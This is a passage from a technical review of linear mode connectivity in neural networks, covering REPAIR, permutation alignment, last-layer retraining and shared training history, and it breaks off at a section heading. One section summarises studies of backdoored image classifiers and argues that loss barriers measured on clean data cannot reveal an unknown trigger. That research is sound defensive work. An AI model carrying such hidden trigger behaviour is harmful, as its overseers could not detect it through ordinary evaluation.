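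The table shows midpoint accuracy, in percent, for aligned pairs of separately trained networks.

| Networks | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the usual width, batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| The same with layer normalization | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
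| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

After the correction, the CIFAR-10 barriers nearly vanish, but the ResNet-50 barrier on ImageNet is still 20.1 points, or 12.9 at double width. For VGG networks, the barrier rises with depth before the correction and is roughly flat across depths afterwards.

The type of normalization explains the large gap between the second and third rows. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. It computes both from the current batch during training but uses stored values afterwards. A blend uses stored values from the endpoints, whose signals are stronger, so it divides its shrunken signal by too large a number. Layer normalization recomputes its statistics for every input, which probably stops the shrinkage from accumulating.

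This also resolved an apparent contradiction. Singh and Jaggi could not reduce the barrier below 16 points with a flexible alignment method, while Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero with simpler ones. Jordan and colleagues attribute the difference to Ainsworth's team having replaced batch normalization with layer normalization. In networks with batch normalization after every convolution, recomputing the stored statistics is mathematically the same as applying REPAIR to the convolutions' outputs. Ainsworth and colleagues later adopted this step for their ImageNet networks. Any barrier between batch-normalized networks is hard to interpret if the researchers did not recompute these statistics.

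*PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) extends REPAIR from two networks to any number. It also makes the estimates of the statistics less noisy by computing them all on the same data, apart from random changes to the images.

### What a vanished barrier had to do with mechanism

A barrier caused by shrinkage shows that some matched units respond differently to the data, because nothing would shrink if every matched pair had a correlation of 1. But the height of the barrier is a poor measure of how much they differ, since it also depends on depth and the type of normalization. The correlations themselves would be more informative, and activation matching already computes them.

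A low correlation between two matched units also doesn't show how they differ. Suppose a unit in network A outputs +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's, and its partner in network B gives the same output on 70% of photographs. If both outputs are equally common in each unit, the correlation is 0.4. B's unit might be a noisier outline detector, or it might detect grass in a collection where 70% of the animals stand on their usual ground. In both cases, the average of the two units is +1 or −1 on 70% of photographs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.7 and REPAIR multiplies the average by about 1.2. The loss of variance and the correction at this unit are therefore the same whether B's unit detects outlines or grass.

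REPAIR can't force every pair of networks to connect, whatever their differences. It has only two adjustable numbers per channel and doesn't fit them to the labels. When Jordan and colleagues applied it to unaligned networks, it helped near the endpoints, but the midpoint still did badly. However, as they acknowledge, the repaired blend no longer lies on the straight line between the two sets of weights. A pair that needs REPAIR is therefore not linearly connected in the strict sense, and a repaired barrier of zero is a weaker finding than a zero barrier without REPAIR.

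Blends of two networks can also perform well after repair when the networks have a known difference. Jordan and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in two, with one half containing 80% of the images from the first 50 classes and 20% of those from the other 50, and the other half containing the rest. A network trained on each half did better on the classes it had seen more often. After alignment and REPAIR, many blends had a lower test loss than either endpoint. The difference between the networks may have been shallow, though, since much of it was in how readily each network guessed each class. Scaling down one endpoint's scores for its overrepresented classes worked better than the best blend.

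### Features split across several units

One-to-one matching assumes that each unit has a counterpart in the other network, but a network can spread one feature over two units or duplicate it. Suppose two networks, each with three hidden units, compute relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) exactly. Network A has two units for x₁, each with an outgoing weight of ½, and one unit for x₂ with an outgoing weight of 1. Network B has one unit for x₁ and two for x₂. The two networks share a mechanism in all five senses.

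Every pairing matches at least one of A's x₁ units with one of B's x₂ units. At the midpoint, the resulting unit responds to the average of x₁ and x₂, so for the input (1, −1) the blend returns ¾ instead of 1. If each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, even the best permutation leaves a small barrier of 1/32. There is no clear reason for training to avoid such splits. A relu unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same function as two units with all weights equal to √½. The sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases, so weight decay does not favor either one.

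It is less clear how often this happens in trained networks. Jordan and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of two aligned ResNet-50 networks and found that some pairs looked nearly identical while others had no close match. In residual networks, all layers that add to the same running total must also share one reordering, so a unit's best match in one layer may be a poor match in the next.

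However, Singh and Jaggi's method allowed each unit to match a weighted mix of units and still left the 16-point barrier, while one-to-one matching with REPAIR left 1.5 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at least, shrinkage mattered much more than split features. The 20 points that remain for ResNet-50 on ImageNet could come from split features, insufficient width, a poor search or real differences between the networks, and we can't distinguish these causes from the barrier.

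### A pair that no permutation connects

Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks small enough that every permutation can be checked. Each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is positive when x₁ is below 0 and x₂ is above 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units each.

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 − x₁ and relu(−x₂) | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) | −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) |
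| Network B | relu(x₁) and 1 + x₂ | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) | −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) |

An output of 0 or more counts as a positive label. Both networks label every input correctly and produce identical outputs. But network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B tests them in the reverse order.

With two units in each hidden layer, there are four ways to reorder B. For two of them, the weights into the first hidden layer cancel, so the midpoint outputs −1 for every input and classifies them all as negative. For the other two, the midpoint outputs −relu(x₁ − x₂) and classifies an input as positive whenever x₁ is at most x₂. Each midpoint is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, so this barrier is the minimum over all permutations.

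Whether the pair refutes the "necessary" claim depends on the definition of a shared mechanism. The pair refutes it if sharing a mechanism means making the same predictions, computing the same function on these inputs or having the same invariances. The pair also refutes it if sharing a mechanism means following the same steps, provided the algorithm consists only of two independent tests and a sum. If the algorithm also fixes which test comes first, the networks follow different steps and the barrier is consistent with the claim. Comparing representations gives a mixed answer because the second hidden layers are identical but the first ones are not linear maps of each other.

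The pair doesn't refute the conjectures of Entezari or Lubana and colleagues, which cover only solutions that SGD finds. Ainsworth and colleagues take it as a sign that training favors solutions that connect, though they can't say how. They also note that the same construction extends to larger networks, such as residual networks that do the same computation in different layers. If training ever produced two such networks, an alignment method that only reorders units within layers would leave a barrier between them.

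### Pairs, triples and whole basins

Permutations could connect every pair of networks without placing them all in one basin. Sharma and colleagues call this weak connectivity and distinguish it from strong connectivity, where all the networks share one basin after permutation. Sharing a mechanism is transitive, but weak connectivity guarantees nothing comparable, because the permutation that connects network B to network C may differ from the one that connects B to network A.

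Sharma and colleagues tested this by training three networks separately, aligning A and B each to C, and measuring the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. So connecting A and B to the same reference network didn't put them in the same basin. The higher barrier may be another failure of the alignment search, since the errors of two imperfect alignments add up. Until someone settles that, we can't safely sort trained networks into mechanisms by their connection to a reference network.

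The formal wording of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture is stronger than either version because it gives each network a single permutation that connects it to every other network, with the others left in their original order. Sharma and colleagues point out that any two networks would then be joined by two barrier-free straight segments without reordering either network. They know of no direct evidence for this.

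Merging many networks at once gives some further evidence. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned and averaged five small networks trained on handwritten digits. The average had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, though handwritten digits are the easiest case. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticizes the method because it aligns each network to the average of the others, which may lie outside any basin. The paper proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This requires only that the two networks at each step connect, so success wouldn't show that all the originals share a basin.

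The best evidence that permutations match units with related roles comes from reusing them. Sharma and colleagues computed one permutation at the end of training and applied it to the same two networks at earlier points. The error barrier dropped from about 70% to between 3% and 8% throughout. They also took the pattern of weights that repeated pruning had kept in network A and imposed it on the aligned network B. B could then be retrained to full accuracy with about 7% of its weights, which failed without the alignment. A permutation that happened to work for only one average of the two networks would be unlikely to do either, so matched units probably have related roles.

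### Networks whose units keep their places

If unit order causes barriers, fixing the order during training should remove them without a search for matching units. Bürgin and colleagues study when this works. They call a network's neurons identifiable if separate runs put the same feature on the same unit. A method from Lim and colleagues encourages this by freezing a random selection of the weights at random values that are the same in every run. This removes every permutation symmetry, because the units are no longer interchangeable.

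But removing the exact symmetry is not enough to lower the barrier. When the frozen weights were all zero, the barrier between separate runs stayed high, and activation matching lowered it about as well as in ordinary networks. Bürgin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the data. A unit that can't read one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from neighboring pixels, so two units with different frozen weights can still take each other's roles with only slightly larger weights.

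This shows that the phrase "up to architectural symmetries" is too narrow. These networks have no permutation symmetry left, so under a literal reading the barrier would count as a sign of different mechanisms, even though reordering the units shows that much of the barrier comes from where the units are placed.

Larger frozen weights did give low barriers without alignment in fully connected networks, and to some degree in ResNets. The barrier also depended on how many dimensions the data varied in. In networks with 64 hidden units trained on synthetic data, accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 points with 2 dimensions, 15.7 points with 8 and 6.1 points with 32, though each figure comes from only two pairs. With few dimensions, many units' frozen weights are nearly equivalent on the data, so swapping those units again has little effect.

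These low barriers occur when the frozen weights dominate the trained ones. All the networks then stay close to the same random network, so the barriers are low partly because the networks have less room to differ. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose frozen weights dominate can't approximate certain functions well, and they expect a general trade-off between keeping features in place and learning new ones.

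## No barrier, different mechanism: linear models and rare inputs

A model with two weights is enough to refute the "sufficient" claim, that a low barrier implies a shared mechanism. Let

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose that in every training example x₁ and x₂ both equal the right answer y. For the cows and camels, x₁ could be a score for the animal's outline and x₂ a score for the ground, with 1 for cow or grass and −1 for camel or sand.

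The model with weights (1, 0) copies the outline score, and the model with weights (0, 1) copies the ground score. Both have zero loss. Interpolating between them gives weights (α, 1 − α) and output αy + (1 − α)y = y, so the loss stays zero along the path and there is no barrier. But for a cow on sand, the input is (1, −1). The first model outputs 1, the second outputs −1, and the midpoint outputs 0. The first model ignores changes to the ground and the second ignores changes to the outline, so they have different invariances.

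The barrier might be zero only because the training data never separate the two scores. We can check this with photographs in which the animal and the ground always conflict, so that x₁ = y and x₂ = −y, where y is 1 or −1, using squared error as the loss.

| α (share of the outline model) | Output when y = 1 | Loss | Matching mix of endpoint losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
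| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

The loss along the path never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the endpoint losses, so the barrier is zero here too, although one endpoint is always right and the other always wrong. The endpoint losses, 0 and 4, are enough to tell the two apart.

### Why linear models never have a barrier

The same thing happens whenever a model's output is linear in the weights that differ between the endpoints. Write the output as f(x) = w·h(x), where h(x) is a list of numbers computed from the input in a fixed way. The blend's output on any input is then the blend of the endpoints' outputs. If the loss ℓ is convex in the output, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, then for each input

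ℓ(αf_A(x) + (1 − α)f_B(x)) ≤ αℓ(f_A(x)) + (1 − α)ℓ(f_B(x))

Averaged over a dataset, the right-hand side becomes the same weighted average of the endpoint losses that the barrier formula subtracts. The barrier is therefore zero between any two sets of weights, even random ones, on every dataset. This holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because both are convex. Since the barrier is the same for every pair, it gives no information about whether two linear models share a mechanism.

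The guarantee applies to the loss but not to the accuracy. Suppose two linear classifiers each misclassify a different 10% of the images, and each is much more confident in its mistakes than the other is in its right answers on those images. The midpoint then gets all 20% wrong, which is an error barrier of 10 points. But if both endpoints classify an image correctly, every blend does too, because the right class has the highest score at both endpoints and so everywhere between them. Two linear classifiers that make no mistakes on a dataset therefore have no barrier on it in loss or accuracy.

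The argument applies exactly when two networks differ only in their last layer, which is common in practice. It doesn't apply to arbitrary pairs of networks, because deep networks are not linear in all their weights.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier multiplies the hidden values before it by a weight matrix and adds a constant to get one score per class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reduced a network's reliance on a cue by retraining this layer. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted to a small dataset in which the cue is no longer correlated with the label. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the second stage is logistic regression.

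Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background matches the bird in all but 240 (about 5%) of the 4,795 training pictures. The researchers divide the pictures into four groups by bird and background and report accuracy on the group where the network does worst. The other datasets have similar cues. In CelebA the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task that Juneja and colleagues also used, the cue is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

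The table gives accuracy in percent. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On two of the four datasets, these results matched or beat the best methods of the time, including those that need group labels for the whole training set.

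Kirichenko and colleagues did not measure barriers, but the networks before and after retraining differ only in the last layer, and the scores are linear in that layer's weights. No loss barrier can therefore appear on the straight line between them, whether on the training data, the balanced data or any single group. Yet on Waterbirds, retraining shrank the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 23 points to about 1, and the network went from relying heavily on the background to hardly using it.

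The new network probably isn't exactly invariant to the background, so Lubana and colleagues' definition separates the two networks only if it allows some tolerance. Any tolerance between the two gaps works here.

The two-weight model is also a fair caricature of these networks. In an appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues report that a Waterbirds network's class scores are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. They also trained a network on pictures whose backgrounds always matched the birds. It got 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds and was outvoted by its own background features. (In the two-weight model, the corresponding weights would be something like 0.3 for the bird and 0.7 for the background.)

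Retraining the last layer has limits because it can only reweight what the earlier layers compute. In one experiment, the top half of each image was a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label in training, and the bottom half was a harder picture. The network ignored the bottom half and got 0% accuracy on the groups where the digit and label didn't match. A linear classifier could still recover the bottom half's class from the hidden values when it showed other digits or clothing, but it was much less accurate for cars and trucks. Retraining also only partly shifted a standard ImageNet classifier from texture toward shape. The share of images with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from scratch on images without their usual texture.

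### What followed

Later work has disputed how much last-layer retraining achieves and why. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious cues. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* reports a similar result with planted cues, using the method as a baseline. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a box, a network with a retrained last layer was 36.3% accurate on images with a randomized box, compared with 17.5% after fine-tuning the whole network at a small learning rate. This was still far below the 71.6% that the same network scored on images without boxes.

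A difference in the retraining data may explain part of this. Lubana and colleagues retrained on images with no box, while Kirichenko and colleagues used images that contain the cue but in which it doesn't predict the label. In the two-weight model, images without the cue have x₂ = 0, so the loss doesn't depend on w₂ and training leaves that weight unchanged. If x₂ is instead 1 or −1 at random, the average loss is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², so training pushes w₂ to zero.

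*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still described last-layer retraining as the state of the art for improving the worst group's accuracy. It was unclear why retraining sometimes helped even when its data came from the same skewed source as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the gains come mainly from better group balance in the retraining data, and that retraining brings no improvement when the balance is the same as in training. Methods that seemed not to need balanced groups were balancing them implicitly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. The experiments didn't support the team's first guess, which was that the hidden values of training examples collapse toward their class averages and bias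 the original last layer, and that fresh data avoid this.

The convexity argument still holds whether or not retraining succeeds, so the barrier doesn't indicate whether it did.

### Mechanisms of similar complexity

Lubana and colleagues note that any two solutions of a linear system y = Wx interpolate without a barrier, regardless of their prediction mechanisms, and mark this as an exception in the summary of their findings. They regard such exceptions as mainly theoretical, because their proof for a network with one hidden layer allows a barrier-free line only between mechanisms of similar complexity (the number of bends needed to predict the label).

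The linear exception occurs inside their relu network. An attribute of complexity 0 is zero for one class and positive for the other. Suppose two such attributes always agree in training, so x₁ = x₂ = y, where y is 0 or 1. Give each network a single hidden unit, with one computing relu(x₁) and the other relu(x₂). Both units are active on the same training inputs, so relu acts linearly along the line between the networks, and every network on that line outputs y on the training data. On the input (1, −1), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

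Networks that rely on attributes of similar complexity can be joined by a barrier-free line, but they aren't always. Suppose two attributes, x₁ and x₂, each have complexity 2, with the value 0 in one class and −1 or 1 in the other. Network A computes |x₁| with two units, as ½relu(2x₁) + ½relu(−2x₁), and network B computes |x₂| the same way. The signs of x₁ and x₂ are independent, but |x₁| and |x₂| always equal the label, so both networks are perfect on these data. Their midpoint outputs ½|x₁ + x₂|, which is 0 instead of 1 whenever the signs differ. Swapping B's units gives ½|x₁ − x₂|, which fails whenever the signs agree, so there is a barrier under both orders.

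This example also contradicts a remark in the appendix of Lubana and colleagues' paper. To predict whether two networks will connect, they compare the share of hidden units that are on for each input, and they state that a pair with no difference in this share must be connectable after permutation. In the example, every input of the second class turns on exactly one of the two units in each network, so the shares are identical. But connectivity depends on whether one fixed reordering makes the same units switch on for every input, which the shares don't determine.

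They give another reason to expect few exceptions in practice. They argue that if two equally complex attributes both predict the label, SGD learns both, so no separate mechanism is left for another network to learn. SGD does learn both in the two-weight model. Because x₁ = x₂, the two weights always receive the same gradient, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. Training from small starting weights therefore ends close to (½, ½), and two such runs on the same data would learn nearly the same weights.

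The second half doesn't follow. Another copy, trained on data where the ground varies independently of the animal, ends at (1, 0). This solution also fits the original data perfectly, and no barrier separates it from (½, ½). But for a cow on sand, the (½, ½) model outputs 0 and the (1, 0) model outputs 1. Only the second is invariant to the ground, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar by the same paper's definition. This is also the usual case in last-layer retraining, where one network uses the cue along with the right feature and the other uses only the right feature.

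When attributes differ in complexity, networks trained with SGD tend to rely on the simpler one. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on data with attributes of complexity 0 and 4, both perfectly predictive. Its loss didn't change when only the simple attribute remained informative, but rose by about 19 times its original value when only the complex one did. This network connected without any permutation to one trained on the simple attribute alone. The barrier their theorem predicts thus usually arises only when the two networks learned from different data.

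### Mechanistic connectivity

Ordinary connectivity can join networks with different mechanisms, so Lubana and colleagues define a stronger version called mechanistic connectivity. It uses counterfactual datasets, each made by randomizing one attribute and keeping the labels. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if, on every counterfactual dataset, both minimize the loss and the path has no loss barrier.

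This definition excludes the two-weight pair. On the dataset with a randomized ground, the model with weights (0, 1) has a high loss, so it isn't a minimizer and the pair fails before any interpolation. More generally, if both endpoints have almost no loss on every counterfactual dataset, then changing any single attribute leaves both losses almost unchanged. The two models are therefore mechanistically similar, up to the tolerance, whatever the loss along the path between them.

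The requirement is also too strict in some cases. Two identical copies of the ground model aren't mechanistically connected, because neither does well when the ground is random. And if only the outline and the ground predict the label, no network can pass. A cow on sand is labeled "cow" in the dataset that randomizes the ground and "camel" in the dataset that randomizes the outline, so every network fails on one of the two. One way to fix this is to randomize only the attributes that a network ought to ignore. The test then measures whether each endpoint ignores them, which one can check on each endpoint separately.

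Without the requirement that the endpoints do well, the definition asks only for a line without a barrier on each counterfactual dataset. Every pair of linear models meets that condition by convexity, including the outline model and the ground model. So the definition separates mechanisms by evaluating the endpoints, and the interpolation matters only to someone who wants to use the networks in between.

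### Differences on rare inputs

Deep networks can also have no measurable barrier for a reason unrelated to linearity. A barrier is an average over a dataset, and two networks may differ only on inputs that contribute little to that average.

Suppose the loss on any one input lies between 0 and M, and two networks give different outputs on a fraction p of inputs. Their average losses can then differ by at most pM, since all the other inputs contribute equally to both. A similar bound holds for the barrier. Split the data into the common inputs and the rare ones. At each point on the line,

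excess loss = (1 − p)·(excess on common inputs) + p·(excess on rare inputs)

If there is no barrier on the common inputs, the first term is at most zero. The second is at most pM, so the barrier on the full data is at most pM, however differently the networks treat the rare inputs.

For p = 1/10,000, the barrier in error rate (M = 1) is at most 0.01 percentage points, 200 times smaller than the 2% cut-off that Frankle and colleagues used. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but even if the blend's loss on every rare input were 20 above the matching mix, the barrier would be only 0.002. Conversely, an error barrier of 2 points can't come from inputs this rare alone, so it must reflect what happens on more common inputs.

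The barrier is measured on a finite sample, which may contain no rare inputs. A random test set of 10,000 examples contains none with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 0.37. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 30,000 examples. With 512 examples, the number Juneja and colleagues used to estimate each convexity gap, the chance of including none is 95%. Even if a test set contains one rare input, that input can change the number of errors by at most one.

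A larger test set would therefore help less than a set of the rare inputs themselves. But anyone with such a set can compare the two networks' answers on it, so interpolation is again unnecessary.

Backdoors are the best-studied example of a difference that appears only on rare inputs, because researchers plant them on purpose and know the trigger. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained two VGG networks on CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which had a small pattern in one corner and a false label. The networks misclassified 15% and 13% of clean images, close to the 12% for an untampered network. On images with the pattern, they gave the attacker's label at least 98% of the time.

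The researchers then used 2,500 clean images to fit a curved path between the two networks. A tenth of the way along it, the network classified 88% of clean images correctly and gave triggered images the attacker's label only 1.1% of the time. So a path of low error on clean images joined networks that behave in opposite ways on triggered images. Because the path was curved and fitted, this isn't evidence about straight lines, but it does show that low error on clean images is weak evidence of how a network behaves on triggered ones.

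The same study found that whether a barrier exists can depend on which loss is measured. Along a path between an ordinary network and one trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that alter the prediction), the loss under attack had a barrier but the ordinary loss did not.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports significant error barriers on the linear path between a backdoored network and every version of it purified by a defense, and concludes that backdoored and purified networks lie in separate basins. It also finds that existing defenses stop at networks still close to the backdoored one, and that pushing the network further away makes the repair harder to undo. Here different mechanisms did come with barriers, which fits the "sufficient" claim. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so the results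 don't show that measuring barriers would reveal an unknown one.

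## Shared training history and disagreement among connected networks

Most pairs of networks known to have no barrier between them spent part of their training as a single network. That shared training could lower the barrier and could separately leave both networks with the same features. If so, the low barrier and the shared mechanism have a common cause, and measuring the barrier adds little evidence of a shared mechanism once we know how the networks were trained.

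### Splitting one run into two

Frankle and colleagues found that copies of ResNet-20 need to share only the first 3% of training to end up linearly connected. The figure is 1.5% for VGG-16, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) puts the usual figure at about 10%.

Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for the full number of steps after the split, and the barriers were the same. The connected copies also don't end up close together. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between two connected copies was more than half the distance a network travels from its random start to the end of training. For ResNet-50 it was about a quarter.

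Starting from shared pretrained weights has the same effect. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned networks on photographs, drawings and chest X-rays and generally found no barrier between two runs that began from the same pretrained weights. According to the survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), such networks also make similar mistakes and have similar features. Networks trained from separate random starts make different mistakes, have different features and lie in different basins.

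These results fit the claim that a low barrier is sufficient for a shared mechanism, but pretraining could have produced the low barrier and the similar features independently. Separating the two explanations requires varying the mechanism while keeping the history fixed, or the reverse. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one language model, and the copies still ended up in separate basins. Lubana and colleagues found a barrier between a network and its fine-tuned version when the learning rate was large. A shared history therefore makes a low barrier likely but doesn't guarantee one. A barrier between networks with a shared history is also more informative than one between independently trained networks, whose units are in different orders and can produce a barrier for that reason alone.

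### What connected copies have in common

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, looks for what a shared history leaves behind in the weights. It uses the fact that any weight matrix W is a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to the layer's output, with strength σ. The strengths are called singular values and the patterns singular vectors. The "top" singular vectors are those of the strongest pieces.

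During training, the strongest pieces grow fastest, and their directions settle well before the end. The network's loss also depends mostly on them, since deleting the weaker half of the pieces from every matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full network. Yunis therefore expected copies that split after the top directions had settled to share those directions.

To test this, he compared the j-th strongest piece in a matrix of one network with the j-th strongest in the same matrix of the other, using the score

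agreement = |(uⱼ · uⱼ′)(vⱼ · vⱼ′)|

which is 1 if the directions match and 0 if the u's or the v's are at right angles. The networks were an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. In all four, copies with no barrier between them shared a small number of top singular vectors. Agreement was close to zero beyond the first hundred pieces.

Two interventions support the connection between linear connectivity and matching top singular vectors. In one, the networks trained separately up to the split step, then saw the same batches in the same order. They had neither linear connectivity nor matching top singular vectors, so the architecture and the data don't determine those vectors. In the other, Yunis added random noise to the weights before the top singular vectors had settled. As he increased the noise, the barrier rose and the agreement between the vectors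 disappeared together. The noise could have caused both, though, and Yunis does not claim to have fully explained why linear connectivity occurs.

His proposed explanation is that averaging preserves what the networks share. At the midpoint, a piece that both networks have keeps its full strength, while a piece that only one has is halved. A signal that depends on unshared pieces in two successive layers arrives at a quarter of its strength. This does little harm if the unshared pieces are weak, but it ruins the network if they are strong.

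If this is right, a low barrier between related networks does reflect something inside them, since their strongest pieces are the same and in the same places. Another experiment in the thesis suggests that these pieces can hold the mechanism. Each training image combined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. An ordinary small network relied entirely on the digit, and the top two singular vectors of its first layer were digit detectors. Yunis then trained a series of new networks, preventing each from using the top three input directions of any earlier one. Later networks relied on the vehicle, and swapping the vehicle pictures pushed their error above 70%.

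However, the method did not work on larger image classifiers, where the new networks resembled ordinary reruns. Yunis suggests that directions orthogonal to the old ones can still carry the same information.

The agreement score is a flawed measure of shared mechanism because it depends on the order of the units. Reordering a layer shuffles the entries of u, so a shuffled copy of a 512-unit layer would typically score a few hundredths or less against the original, although it computes the same function in the same way. Low scores between networks without a common training history therefore don't show that the networks work differently. The thesis cites Ito, Yamada and Kumagai's finding that the permutations that connect separately trained networks line up their top singular vectors, so the strongest pieces of these networks may well match once their units are in the same order.

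The score also ignores signs. Swapping the two units of the network that returns its input flips the sign of every weight, so the swapped network's agreement with the original is 1, the maximum, even though the barrier between them is high.

### Many endpoints at once

In a 2022 paper that became a chapter of the thesis, Yunis and colleagues extend the interpolation test from two networks to many. They train one network up to a chosen point, then split it into P copies that see the data in different orders. After the copies finish training, the researchers take random weighted averages of all P sets of weights and compare the training loss of these averages with that of the trained copies, called the endpoints. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the endpoints, which is a filled triangle for three networks and a solid tetrahedron for four.

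The tasks were a regression problem and image classification on CIFAR-10 with several networks, including a ResNet and the small convolutional network LeNet. When the copies split late enough, almost every point in the hull had a lower training loss than the nearest endpoint. Random steps away from an endpoint almost always raised the loss, so the hull is unusual and the loss around an endpoint isn't flat in every direction.

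The hull is also high-dimensional. P points can span at most P − 1 dimensions, and the endpoints spanned all of them in every task, including with more than 300 endpoints of LeNet. Randomly scattered points would do the same, but here the loss stayed low throughout the hull, so the variation among copies was not limited to a few directions, such as one for each of the ten classes.

The researchers then tested whether the endpoints computed similar functions. They counted the training examples that every endpoint of a hull classified correctly, and those that every endpoint of every hull classified correctly. In networks that didn't fit the training data perfectly, the count for one hull was substantially below the number that a single endpoint classified correctly, and the count across hulls was lower still. They concluded that the endpoints of a hull do not compute similar functions and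 that the ability to interpolate is only loosely related to functional similarity.

### How many shared answers to expect

That conclusion needs a baseline, because the number of examples that every network in a group gets right falls as the group grows. The table shows the percentage of examples that all the networks get right if each is 90% accurate.

| Networks | Same errors | Independent errors | Least possible |
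|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 | 59 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 35 | 0 |
| 20 | 90 | 12 | 0 |

If each network is right on 90% of the examples and their errors are independent, n networks are all right on a fraction 0.9ⁿ. Five networks would all be right on only 59% of the examples, although any two of them would agree on at least 81%. A large hull can therefore have a low count even when any two of its endpoints agree on most examples.

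The comparison between hulls has the same problem. Adding a second hull can only lower the count, because more networks must be right at once. With five networks in each hull and independent errors, the count would drop from 59% to 35% even if networks from different hulls differed no more than networks from the same hull. A fairer test would compare ten endpoints from one hull with five from each of two hulls.

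The results rule out identical errors within a hull, because if the errors were identical, the count would equal the accuracy of one endpoint. It is hard to tell from these counts how much the endpoints disagree.

Frankle and colleagues counted how many images two copies of a network classified differently, and varied when in training the copies split. For ordinary networks, they saw no relationship between this number and the barrier. Copies of ResNet-20 that split at random initialization disagreed on about as many images as copies that split later and had no barrier, even though averaging the weights of the early-split copies gave a network with chance-level accuracy.

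The barrier fell from about its maximum to zero, but the amount of disagreement hardly changed. This is a direct problem for treating the barrier as a measure of similar behavior.

In pruned networks, by contrast, the barrier and the disagreement fell together, even after allowing for better accuracy. The team trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their values at or near the start of training, and trained again. When the remaining weights were reset to their random starting values, pruned copies of ResNet-20 had a barrier between them and an error of about 11% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They disagreed on about 1,100 images, which is 50% of the 2,200 possible if they never misclassified the same image. When the weights were reset to a slightly later point in training, the barrier disappeared and the error fell to 8.5%. The copies then disagreed on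 about 350 images, or 21% of the possible 1,700.

The barrier correlates with similarity of behavior in some kinds of network but not others. Pruning leaves a network with little spare capacity, which might force connected copies to use their remaining capacity in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Ensembles inside one basin

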